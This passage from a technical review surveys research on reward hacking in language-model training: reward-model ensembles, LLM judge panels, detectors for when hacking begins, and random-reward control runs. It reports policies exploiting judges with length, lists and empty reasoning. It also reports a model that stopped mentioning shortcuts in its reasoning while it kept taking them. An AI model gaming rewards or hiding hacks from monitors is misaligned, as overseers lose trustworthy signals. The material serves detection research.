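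The design probably makes ensembles look more effective than they would be with human annotators. Flipping labels at random favours no particular kind of response, so the five models don't learn a common bias from the noise. Real annotators may share a preference for long or confident answers. In this experiment, any such preference in the gold model counts as true quality.

### Why differences in pretraining help

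Eisenstein and colleagues used human-labelled data and reached the less favourable conclusion that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. They could then compare *pretraining ensembles*, whose members come from different pretraining runs, with *fine-tuning ensembles*, whose members share one.

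The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But they disagreed on responses selected for high reward. When two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time, for both summaries and assistant replies.

The researchers then took the responses that one model ranked highest and scored them with the others. Models from the same pretraining run rated these responses much more highly than models from other runs did. Fine-tuning data are limited, so a reward model depends heavily on what it learned in pretraining when it judges an unfamiliar response. Models with the same pretraining therefore tend to make the same errors on such responses, and averaging their scores preserves those errors. Averaging cancels more of the errors when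 the models come from different pretraining runs, because their errors are more independent.

Ensembles gave a modest benefit. In best-of-n selection of summaries with the largest reward models, an even larger reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble and 90% with a pretraining ensemble. When a policy was trained on the reward from a single model, the larger model's scores often fell while the training reward rose. With pretraining ensembles, this happened only when the members were of the smallest size.

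Even the pretraining ensembles did not prevent several exploits. About 8% of the assistant replies in the human preference data used a list format, but about half of the policy's replies did after training on the ensemble's reward. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the source. When the reward measured factual consistency, the policy learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong.

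Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these failures to preferences that all members share. The list format is a weaker example than the others because only three of the five members pushed a policy to the 50% level when used alone. This means an ensemble mean can reproduce an exploit even when not every member favors it.

The two studies also differ on how much cautious rules help. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the plain mean was best or nearly best in most comparisons, with cautious rules slightly ahead only for smaller models on one summarising task. Coste and colleagues found cautious rules clearly better with noisy labels and 44-million-parameter reward models. These results are consistent if small models trained on noisy labels make more errors that differ between ensemble members, because a cautious rule can act only on errors that make the members disagree.

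### Why disagreement misses shared mistakes

A short calculation explains both the benefit of ensembles and its limit. Let q be a response's true quality. Suppose member j gives the score

r_j = q + c + u_j

where c is an error that all members share and u_j is a private error, independent of c and of the other members' errors. With J members, the error of the mean is c plus the average of the private errors, so

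error variance of the mean = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

To measure disagreement, we subtract the mean score from each member's score. This removes both q and c, and the expected variance of what remains is

expected disagreement = (1 − 1/J) · Var(u)

The table gives both private and shared errors a variance of 1, then raises the shared variance to 4.

| Members | Error variance of the mean | Same, with shared variance of 4 | Expected disagreement in both cases |
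|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 4.02 | 0.98 |

Increasing an ensemble from five reward models to fifty makes its mean score only slightly more accurate, because averaging doesn't reduce the error the models share. Even a large increase in that shared error has no effect on how much the models disagree.

In the first two cases with several members, the mean's error variance and the disagreement add up to 2, the error variance of one member. So if two ensembles have equally accurate members, the one whose members disagree more has the more accurate mean.

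Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, extend this calculation to members whose errors have any pattern of covariance. Averaging keeps the part of the errors that moves all the scores together, and disagreement measures only the rest. If ρ is the average correlation between members' errors, J members reduce variance as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the table's first case ρ is 0.5, so five members are worth 1.67 independent ones, fifty are worth 1.96, and no number is worth more than 2.

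They also prove that the shared error can't be identified from scores alone, using the same kind of swap as Moya and colleagues. If we add any amount h to a response's true quality and subtract h from every member's error, every score stays the same. High scores from every member are therefore equally consistent with a nearly perfect answer with tiny errors and a worthless answer with a large shared error.

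*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a matching result for training. As an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the policy trained on it approaches the one that the true reward would produce. If the models share a bias, the policy instead approaches the one that their biased average would produce.

Choosing the highest-scoring response makes the remaining error matter more, because it favours responses the ensemble overrates. Afrin and Shihab show that if the errors are normally distributed with variance v and average zero for each prompt, the best-scoring of K responses is overrated by at most √(2v log K) on average. In the table's first case, with K = 12,500, this limit is 6.1 for one member, 4.8 for five and 4.4 for fifty. The first few added members lower the limit most, and increasing K gradually offsets the reduction.

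One experiment tested several rules for combining judges' scores on grade-school mathematics problems with exact answers. A small model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and five judges scored them. Picking the solution with the highest mean score gave a correct answer for 10% of the 120 test problems, although about 37% of the problems had a correct solution among the 32. Panels of five did better than single judges by 2.8 percentage points. Neither the worst-case rule nor the disagreement penalty clearly beat the mean. The small model got only 3% of its attempts right, so these results may not carry over to a strong policy.

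Measuring the shared error requires an outside measure of quality, which has errors of its own. If we compare every member with one stronger judge, that judge's random errors enter all the comparisons and look like a shared error. If the judge's noise has a variance of 0.5, a true error variance of 1.2 for five members would appear to be 1.7. Two outside judges with independent errors would solve this problem, but a suitable pair is hard to find. Afrin and Shihab tried two judges whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

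### Choosing which answers to check

If disagreement reveals likely errors, it should at least help people decide which responses to label. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this with comparisons between summaries. For each new label, they drew 16 random comparisons and chose the one on which the ensemble disagreed most. After 4,096 labels, the reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

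To find out why, they replaced the human labels with labels from a model trained on the full dataset. This gave them the true probability of each label, so they could measure the ensemble's error exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, so even in the larger ensemble, disagreement accounted for about 13% of the variation in error.

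Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. The later comparison of pretraining and fine-tuning ensembles supports this explanation. However, Gleave and Irving's study covers only summaries. Earlier work that trained reward models from scratch for games and simulated robots found that choosing by disagreement often helped.

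Shared pretraining may not be the whole explanation. If each model's own errors are normally distributed with the same variance for every response, the spread of the scores is statistically independent of the error in their mean, even when the models share no mistakes. Disagreement can help identify wrong answers only if errors are larger on some kinds of response than on others. A team that uses disagreement to choose responses for audit should also audit a random sample, because responses that all the models overrate will rarely rank high on disagreement.

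### Panels of language-model judges

Developers increasingly use panels of general-purpose language models as judges, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine such models from seven families. Each model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators.

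The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, while the best single judge scored 71.8%. On a second dataset, the majority vote scored 77.7% and the best judge 84.2%. When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were right on 90.9% of items (290 of 319), whereas unanimous independent judges of the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

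Some of these verdicts may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But ambiguous sentences probably don't explain the whole result, since the judges together were equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges on RewardBench, where they choose the better of two responses.

Disagreement can still be useful during training. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on rewards from two judges that rated responses from 1 to 5. When the ratings differed by more than 1.2 points, they replaced the response's reward with the average for its group, so the policy learned nothing from that response.

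The table shows scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, for one pair of judges.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| Mean of the two | 0.307 |
| Mean of the two, contested responses dropped | 0.347 |

A different pair, which also gave more weight to whichever judge's rating was more certain, did best with a score of 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge in the study. On a set of hard science questions, the gain over the best single judge was 0.6 points and not statistically significant.

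The medical gain is less certain than it looks. In tests of different thresholds on part of HealthBench, dropping 5% of responses raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but dropping 2% lowered it to 0.273. It's hard to see why removing the most contested 2% would hurt when removing 5% helps, so chance differences between training runs may explain much of the pattern. The published intervals for HealthBench account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs.

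The same experiments show a shared bias towards long responses. The untrained model's responses averaged 1,610 characters. After training with any one of four judges alone, the average was between 3,016 and 4,742. For one of these judges, a length penalty cut the average to 1,815 and slightly raised the HealthBench score, so the policy hadn't needed the extra length. If both judges in a pair favour long answers, their ratings agree and the filter keeps those answers in training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that shared biases remain, and that the filter may discard cases in which one judge correctly flags a danger the other misses.

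Judges can also share mistakes because they use the same instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges with a rubric preferred the trained policy to the starting model, even when a strong judge had supplied the training reward. Judges without a rubric preferred the starting model. They found the trained policy's answers less accurate and less concise, and the rubrics gave little weight to either quality. Adding more judges with the same rubric would not have exposed the problem.

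In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) observed a panel of judges fail completely during training. Four language models, one of them the policy itself, estimated the probability that each solution to a grade-school mathematics problem was correct. The reward was the average logarithm of these probabilities. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the panel's reward kept rising. The policy had found patterns of empty reasoning that most of the judges accepted.

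This failure is surprising because averaging logarithms already penalises disagreement. If three judges give a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.75, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.31. A policy therefore gains most from errors that all the judges accept. The judges were fairly small models, and stronger ones might have been harder to fool. In related runs where the policy judged itself, showing it the true answer on 1% of prompts largely prevented the collapse.

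### Does disagreement rise before quality falls?

Disagreement among reward models is a useful warning only if it rises before quality falls, and the published tests don't establish that it does. Coste and colleagues found that variance among the five reward models nearly tripled over a PPO run that used the mean reward and clean labels. With noisy labels, it started higher and grew about 2.5 times. They didn't compare the timing of this growth with the decline in gold score. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less about how to rank responses as policy training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak, but they didn't test whether this change came before quality fell.

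The newer experiments with judges don't establish the order either. Rentschler and Roberts compared the panel's reward with accuracy but didn't track how much the judges' estimates differed. If most judges accepted the empty reasoning, disagreement may well have been low during the worst part of the run.

The closest evidence on timing comes from judges that took no part in training. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy with a weak judge, the policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. At the first measurement, well before the peak, a panel of outside judges rejected many of the credits the training judge had newly awarded. A weak judge makes many mistakes from the start, so these early rejections show that it was unreliable, but not when the policy began to exploit it. The rejections also come from comparing the training judge with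 an outside panel, which can reveal errors that the members of a training ensemble share.

In principle, disagreement among the reward models could rise before or after quality falls. If the policy first exploits an error that only one reward model makes, disagreement will increase early, perhaps before quality suffers. But quality can fall without any increase in disagreement if the policy goes straight to an error the models share. Disagreement may also rise because the policy has learned a good kind of response that the reward models have never seen.

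Disagreement becomes an even weaker warning sign when training penalizes it. In the noisy-label runs of Coste and colleagues, variance rose only about 20% under the variance penalty, yet the penalty alone didn't fully prevent the gold score from declining. Training had discouraged errors on which the reward models disagreed, so the remaining errors were more likely to be shared.

One remedy is to monitor training with a reward model that is not part of the training objective. This model should differ from those in the objective in both its preference data and its pretraining. When Eisenstein and colleagues checked their trained policies with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on the preference data, it detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model trained on those data.

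## Finding when reward hacking began

To judge whether a warning came early, researchers need to know when hacking began, but they can't tell this from ordinary training runs. They therefore set up runs in which they can measure hacking directly, and score how well a detector finds it without access to those measurements.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), an early study of simulated tasks such as traffic control and pandemic response, found that reward hacking often brings abrupt shifts in behaviour, which it calls phase transitions. Smaller models earned a reasonable true reward without hacking, so a developer who tested only those would have had little warning. Since the true reward may be unavailable in practice, the study treated detection as a search for anomalies. Given one trusted policy that people had checked, a detector had to label other policies as acceptable or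 problematic. This tests whether a detector can recognise a hacking policy, but not whether it can find the training step at which the hacking started.

### Planting a bias in the judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created runs with a known onset by planting a flaw in the reward. Their environment, CHERRL, has two judges. A clean judge scores each response against a rubric. A biased judge looks for one irrelevant feature, such as a response praising itself, and returns b = 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The policy trains on

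proxy reward = clean score + α · b

where α is 0.5 in the main experiments. The researchers record the clean score and the bonus separately, so they can see how much of a rise in reward comes from the planted bias.

They track two quantities at every step. The *reward gap* is the average difference between the proxy reward and the clean score. The bonus is worth 0.5, so the gap is half the share of responses that earn it. If 22 responses in 100 earn it, the gap is 0.11. The *shortcut share* is the percentage of high-scoring responses (those with a proxy reward of at least 0.99) that contain the shortcut, according to fixed text-matching rules. A response with a clean score of 0.5 needs the bonus to reach 0.99, so the shortcut is more common among high-scoring responses than among responses in general.

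Wang and colleagues smoothed the gap and the shortcut share over five steps, then defined onset as the first step at which both passed their thresholds. They tried gap thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with shortcut share thresholds of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. They used the most frequent onset among the 12 combinations as the reference, and the earliest and latest as the range.

They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. Each task had four planted biases, making eight settings, and the policy learned to hack in six. It did not learn to exploit the preference for certain polite phrases in the instruction task or for a certain format in the health task. The researchers suspect that these features appeared too rarely in the policy's responses for it to learn them during training.

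| Planted preference | Task | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Health | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | Health | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Format | Instructions | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Health | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The ranges show how much an onset can depend on the chosen thresholds. In the format run, the strictest thresholds put it 142 steps later than the loosest. This shortcut seems to have been hard for the policy to produce. When asked directly for each feature, the untrained model produced the format 66% of the time and each of the other three at least 95% of the time.

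The damage from hacking also varied with the planted bias. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. Training with the self-praise bias lowered the score to 36.1, while training with the tone bias raised it slightly, to 43.2. The tone bias therefore prevented most of the possible improvement, but a comparison with the starting model alone would not have shown this.

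### Which shortcuts appear first

The last column of the table gives the *odds ratio* between the shortcut and real success over the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun. This is the odds of finding the shortcut in a successful response divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. For example, if the shortcut appears in 10% of successes and 18% of failures, the ratio is (0.10/0.90)/(0.18/0.82), or 0.51. A ratio of 1 means no association.

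Shortcuts with higher odds ratios generally appeared earlier, probably because rewarding good responses also reinforces whatever tends to accompany them. This fits the growth condition of Moya and colleagues, in which accepted errors spread faster when the changes that favour correct responses also favour the errors.

The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, but with only six runs this is modest evidence. The run with the highest ratio didn't have the earliest onset, and the two self-praise runs account for much of the pattern. The odds ratio also doesn't measure how common a shortcut was at the start, which could affect onset by itself. However, the order stayed the same when the researchers repeated representative runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

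### A comparison of detectors

Wang and colleagues tested several detectors on the six hacked runs. Each detector received prompts and responses from different training steps, but not the clean score, the bonus or the reference onset.

The Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA) is a language model with tools for reading responses, counting patterns and running code. It also has access to the proxy reward. It first compares responses from early and late in training and proposes a possible shortcut. It then measures how common the shortcut is at several training steps in between and searches more closely where the frequency rises.

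The researchers compared it with a general coding agent, Claude Code, running on four different models, and with two simpler monitors. The monitors sampled 16 evenly spaced steps, read three responses at each, and judged each step without comparing it with the others. Both monitors could read the policy's written reasoning, and one also saw the proxy reward.

| Detector | Runs missed | Average error in runs detected (steps) |
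|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 of 6 | 20 |
| RHDA with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model | 0 of 6 | 28 |
| General coding agent, four models | 0 of 6 | 33–70 |
| Fixed monitor without the reward | 3 of 6 | 72 |
| Fixed monitor with the reward | 3 of 6 | 100 |

The general coding agents also missed nothing, so the specialised design helped mostly with locating the onset. All the agents probably outperformed the monitors mainly because they could compare different training steps. A friendly closing phrase looks harmless in one response, but it is suspicious if it is rare at step 50 and appears in almost every response by step 150.

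An agent still has to look at the steps between the first and last checkpoints. In an earlier trial with a different model, RHDA compared little more than those two checkpoints from one run. It correctly reported hacking but put the onset at step 631, where the run ended, instead of step 116.

Every run in the comparison contained hacking, so the results give no false-alarm rate, and a detector that always raised an alarm would also have had a perfect detection rate. Some alarms also rested on doubtful evidence. In the health run with the self-praise bias, one coding agent put the onset at step 158, about 300 steps too early, because responses were getting longer. It might well raise an alarm for the same reason in a run without hacking.

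The detectors also examined each run after it finished, so RHDA could use obvious late examples to decide what to look for in earlier steps. During a live run, it would have had only early, ambiguous examples when a warning was most useful.

### What the reward added

None of these detectors worked from rewards alone, so the comparison can't show how well reward statistics would have done by themselves. But access to the reward didn't improve a weak method. The monitor with access missed the same three runs as the one without, and its estimates for the other three were worse on average.

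The proof about the reward record applies here too. If the share of responses using a shortcut grows from zero to a fifth, the mean reward rises by 0.10, just as it would if the clean score improved by 0.10.

The reward was more useful to the agents, which could combine it with the text. In one run, RHDA used the reward to choose which responses to examine and found that a family of words was increasingly associated with high scores. Those words revealed the shortcut, and RHDA dated the onset to within one step of the reference.

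*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) comes closer to testing reward statistics, but it combines them with other evidence. The study used six detectors together on games and simulated robots. One looks for unusual patterns in ten features of an episode's rewards, including their mean, variance and sudden jumps. On 2,156 expert-labelled episodes, the combined system found 81.7% of the hacking, and 78.4% of its alarms were correct.

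Two of the other detectors compare the proxy reward with the true objective, which developers usually don't have. The combined figures therefore don't show how well the reward features worked on their own. The detector that uses those features also sets its threshold at the 90th percentile of unusualness among its training episodes, so it flags about a tenth of them whether or not any contain hacking.

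### Distance from the starting model

If responses from before training were acceptable, a monitor can measure how far later responses have moved from them. KL divergence does this with token probabilities. In the image-generator test, it gave the earliest sign of hacking, but its value soon fell again.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, instead measure distance inside the reward model. Their model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short list of numbers before scoring it. The training objective favours lists that predict human preferences and penalises any other information they contain about the response. This is meant to discard features such as length when they don't help predict what people prefer.

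The researchers first calculate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these lists for responses from the starting model. For a later response with list s, the distance is

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

This formula, called the *Mahalanobis distance*, gives more weight to changes in directions where the starting model's responses varied little. Suppose those responses have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and the two are uncorrelated. A shift of 0.5 is a distance of 0.5 in the first direction but 5 in the second. Straight-line distance treats the two shifts as equal, and in the researchers' tests it didn't clearly separate hacked responses from normal ones.

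If the starting lists follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution. One can then flag any response if a distance this large would occur less than 1% of the time in the starting model. The share of flagged responses should stay near 1% as long as the policy's responses resemble the original ones, so a rise above that level is a warning signal.

In experiments with four language models, this share stayed low early in training and rose sharply when the policy trained on a standard reward model. Responses that GPT-4 identified as hacked were consistently far from the starting responses. This pattern was unreliable inside a standard reward model, where some outliers were normal responses. A developer would therefore have to train the non-standard reward model to get this signal, but could then use it to monitor a policy trained on a different reward.

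The evidence depends on what GPT-4 counted as hacking. Its instructions listed known faults, such as excessive caution, repetition and answers that missed the question. Responses with these faults look unusual, so the test favours a detector of unusual responses. A wrong answer written in a normal style, such as 10,669 in place of 10,668, might not stand out. The detector could also flag a policy that moved far from its starting point because it had learned a valuable new way of answering.

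### Estimating exploits before they appear

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to measure a model's tendency to exploit its tests while exploits were still too rare to observe. If a policy cheats once in a million attempts, sampling a few thousand responses will probably turn up no cheating. The group started the model's reasoning with text that made cheating more likely, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text unprompted.

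This method is called *importance sampling*. Each exploit counts as p/q instead of 1, where p is the probability that the model would write the opening text itself and q is the probability of drawing that text from its source. For example, if p = 0.0001 and q = 0.1, each exploit counts as 0.001. The average over all attempts, with attempts that contain no exploit counted as 0, estimates the natural exploit rate.

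To get suitable openings, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploitative solutions that contained no reasoning, then had the copy generate reasoning. The original model assigned higher probability to these openings than to ones written by another language model.

| Training step | Estimated exploit rate | Observed exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
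| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |

The early estimates were too low, by a factor of about 100,000 at step 1, because they missed the most common route to an exploit. At step 15, 62.5% of the exploits came after reasoning that contained no words related to cheating, so the model seems to have found them by accident. By step 44, that share had fallen to 16.7%. The estimates missed these accidental exploits because the prepared openings all described deliberate exploitation.

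The trend in the estimates was still useful. The researchers fitted a line to the estimates for each type of exploit and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would eventually pass 10%. By about step 14, the slopes separated all six cases that passed 10% from the ten that didn't.

This result is weaker than it sounds. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had not been trained on exploits, so the method mostly had to tell two kinds of training apart. The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning on exploits instead of reinforcement learning, and they acknowledge that the task was too easy. The pooled estimates in the table fell a thousandfold between steps 6 and 15 while the observed rate rose, so someone watching only those estimates could have concluded that the danger was decreasing.

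### Predicting onset from earlier runs

Developers could also use previous runs to estimate when reward hacking will begin in a new one. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes in the grading. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half the rollouts are hacked. This is a much higher threshold than CHERRL's, so the onset steps in the two studies can't be compared directly.

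The hacking rate before training did not determine when reward hacking began. One policy that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach the halfway point than a policy that rarely hacked. The onset also changed with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts, even when the starting policy was the same.

The number of rollouts per prompt can affect when hacking begins, because training can reinforce a hack only after the policy has produced one. If each rollout has a 1% chance of containing a hack, a group of 16 contains at least one 15% of the time, and a group of 64 does so 47% of the time. In the experiments, using more rollouts per prompt could make hacking start earlier. Putting easy problems first also tended to make hacking dominant sooner, possibly because the policy rarely solved the hard problems that came later, so few correct solutions competed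 with the hacks.

SimHack simulates a training run without updating a language model. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and any other response. At each step, it samples rollouts from these probabilities, then changes the probabilities according to

new probabilities ∝ a × old probabilities + b

Here *a* strengthens or weakens what the policy already does on a prompt, and *b* adds tendencies that spread from other prompts. Both depend on the sampled rollouts and their relative rewards. The researchers estimate *a* and *b* from real runs in which they have labelled every rollout. The working version applies the changes to log-odds so that the results remain valid probabilities.

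The simulator, fitted to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, predicted when reward hacking would begin in a four-billion-parameter model under eight new training plans. Its average error in the median onset was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% when five real runs of the same plan were used to predict the median of five others. The simulator also ranked the plans better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.67 for the real runs.

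The 23.5% mainly measures how much the onset of hacking varies between repeated runs. If two medians of five runs typically differ by that much, even a forecast of the exact long-run median would differ from a new five-run median by roughly 17%. An error of 11.3% is surprisingly low, and with only eight plans, luck may have contributed. The practical test is more convincing. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four problem orders that should delay hacking, and in real training hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders.

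The researchers needed separate tests to tell hacks from correct solutions, so these predictions don't come from reward statistics. The simulator also assumes that new runs use the same prompts and loopholes, so it can't predict an exploit that never appeared in its data. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

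### When training hides the warning sign

Even a good indicator can fail if training puts pressure on it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small run in which training put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. As training went on, the model mentioned shortcuts much less often but kept taking them.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report's measurements. Use of hacking-related words fell by 61%, while solution features associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

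A rough calculation shows how misleading a count of admitted hacks would have been, assuming the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Counting only the hacks that the model mentioned would have shown a decline of about 10%, even though hacking had increased and hidden cases had quadrupled. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Pressure on the reasoning is therefore the likely cause of the drop in mentions, though the main run was small and not part of any production model.

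A model's written reasoning may fail to reveal reward hacking even when training puts no direct pressure on the reasoning. In experiments with open models, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found that adding a KL penalty led models to hack while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. This is perhaps because the penalty kept the reasoning close to what the starting model would have written, while the reward for hacking was large enough to change the final answer. A developer who uses written reasoning to find when hacking began therefore also needs to check the solutions.

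## Control runs, audits and the verdict on a run

Suppose a policy's test score rises by 20 points during training. The reward may have taught it something, or the same number of updates might have raised the score with any reward. A *control run* helps tell these apart. The developer repeats the training with the same starting model, prompts and settings, but assigns each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random. If the control improves too, it improved without any information about which answers were right.

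### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 GRPO steps. Its initial accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4%. True rewards raised it by 29.1 percentage points, random rewards by 21.4, and rewards given only for answers that matched a known wrong label by 24.1. In the random-reward run, the mean reward stays near 0.5 whatever the policy writes, so the reward curve would not have shown the improvement.

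The effect was smaller on other benchmarks and models. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points and true rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions came out after the model's training data ended, true rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from random rewards or got worse.

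Any gain is puzzling because random rewards don't depend on the response. A right answer is as likely to get a negative advantage as a positive one, so the updates should cancel out on average. Researchers have proposed three main explanations.

### Clipping and existing habits

Clipping holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones. Shao and colleagues therefore suggest that GRPO strengthens whatever a model already tends to write, even when the rewards are random.

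Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it couldn't run the code. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If the two accuracy rates had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 59%, accounting for nearly half of the observed gain. Starting each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence cut a Llama model's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%, which may help explain why the gains didn't carry over.

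The evidence that clipping causes the shift is weaker. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the gain didn't reappear within 650 steps, but results without clipping varied a lot between random seeds. In repeated trials on the same model, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025, *Exploration vs Exploitation*) found that accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it.

They also calculated that the random part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than the trials, because random changes partly cancel while small changes in a consistent direction add up. A correction 17 times smaller could therefore match the random part after about 17² (roughly 300) independent contributions.

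Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared several training algorithms on random rewards. GRPO raised the model's accuracy with one seed and lowered it with another. RLOO and REBEL, which don't clip, left accuracy flat. Something in GRPO's update seems to move the policy even when the reward carries no information. Clipping may not be the cause, because RLOO also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

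### Leaked test problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen's training data included MATH-500 problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and had them continue the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly from the partial text. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

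This is strong evidence that problems leaked, but it doesn't establish that the leaks caused the gain from random rewards. Wu and colleagues tested that separately with RandomCalculation, a program that generates arithmetic expressions the model can't have seen. They trained on 700 expressions and kept 300 for validation. True rewards improved the model steadily, random rewards gave small and unstable changes at best, and inverted rewards quickly ruined the model.

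The clean test removed the leak, but it also changed other things. Its long expressions have awkward decimal answers, so the researchers had to replace the usual 1-or-0 reward with a graded one, and a habit that helps on competition problems might not help there. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered correctly when they changed the numbers in benchmark questions, which stored answers can't explain, although a memorised method could.

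In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of memorization by measuring *perplexity*, the exponential of the model's average surprise per token, which is low for predictable text. As Qwen trained on incorrect rewards, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell while that of the full text rose. The model was becoming more certain of the answers but worse at predicting the surrounding text. In Llama and OLMo models, both perplexities rose.

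Yan and colleagues could also raise or lower Qwen's performance on the leaked problems by changing the strength of certain neurons in its middle layers. Their choice of examples weakens this analysis somewhat, because they treated any question that went from wrong to right during training as leaked, which would include questions the model had newly learned to format correctly.

### Model strength and dormant ability

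Chen and colleagues prefer a third explanation, that strong models benefit from random rewards because fewer of their responses are wrong and can earn reward by accident. If n of a group's G responses are right, true rewards would give the right ones a combined reward, measured from the group average, of

n(G − n)/G

Chen and colleagues prove that the average loss of this preference for right answers under random rewards equals the same expression. Random rewards therefore remove the whole preference on average, so the formula can't explain why accuracy rises. The formula also gives the same loss, 1.75, for 2 right answers in 16 as for 14 in 16. A further theorem distinguishes these cases by showing that a smaller part of the loss comes from rewarding wrong answers in stronger models.

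Their experiments are more persuasive than the formula. A Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps of random rewards, before unstable gradients ruined the run. The effect is therefore not confined to Qwen, and a weaker Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters did not gain as much. Leaked problems could still explain the Llama model's improvement, because Chen and colleagues report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both its base model and its teacher.

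Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided this difficulty by generating new arithmetic word problems. They took versions of OLMo-2, a seven-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its original training, and trained each one for 500 steps with reinforcement learning.

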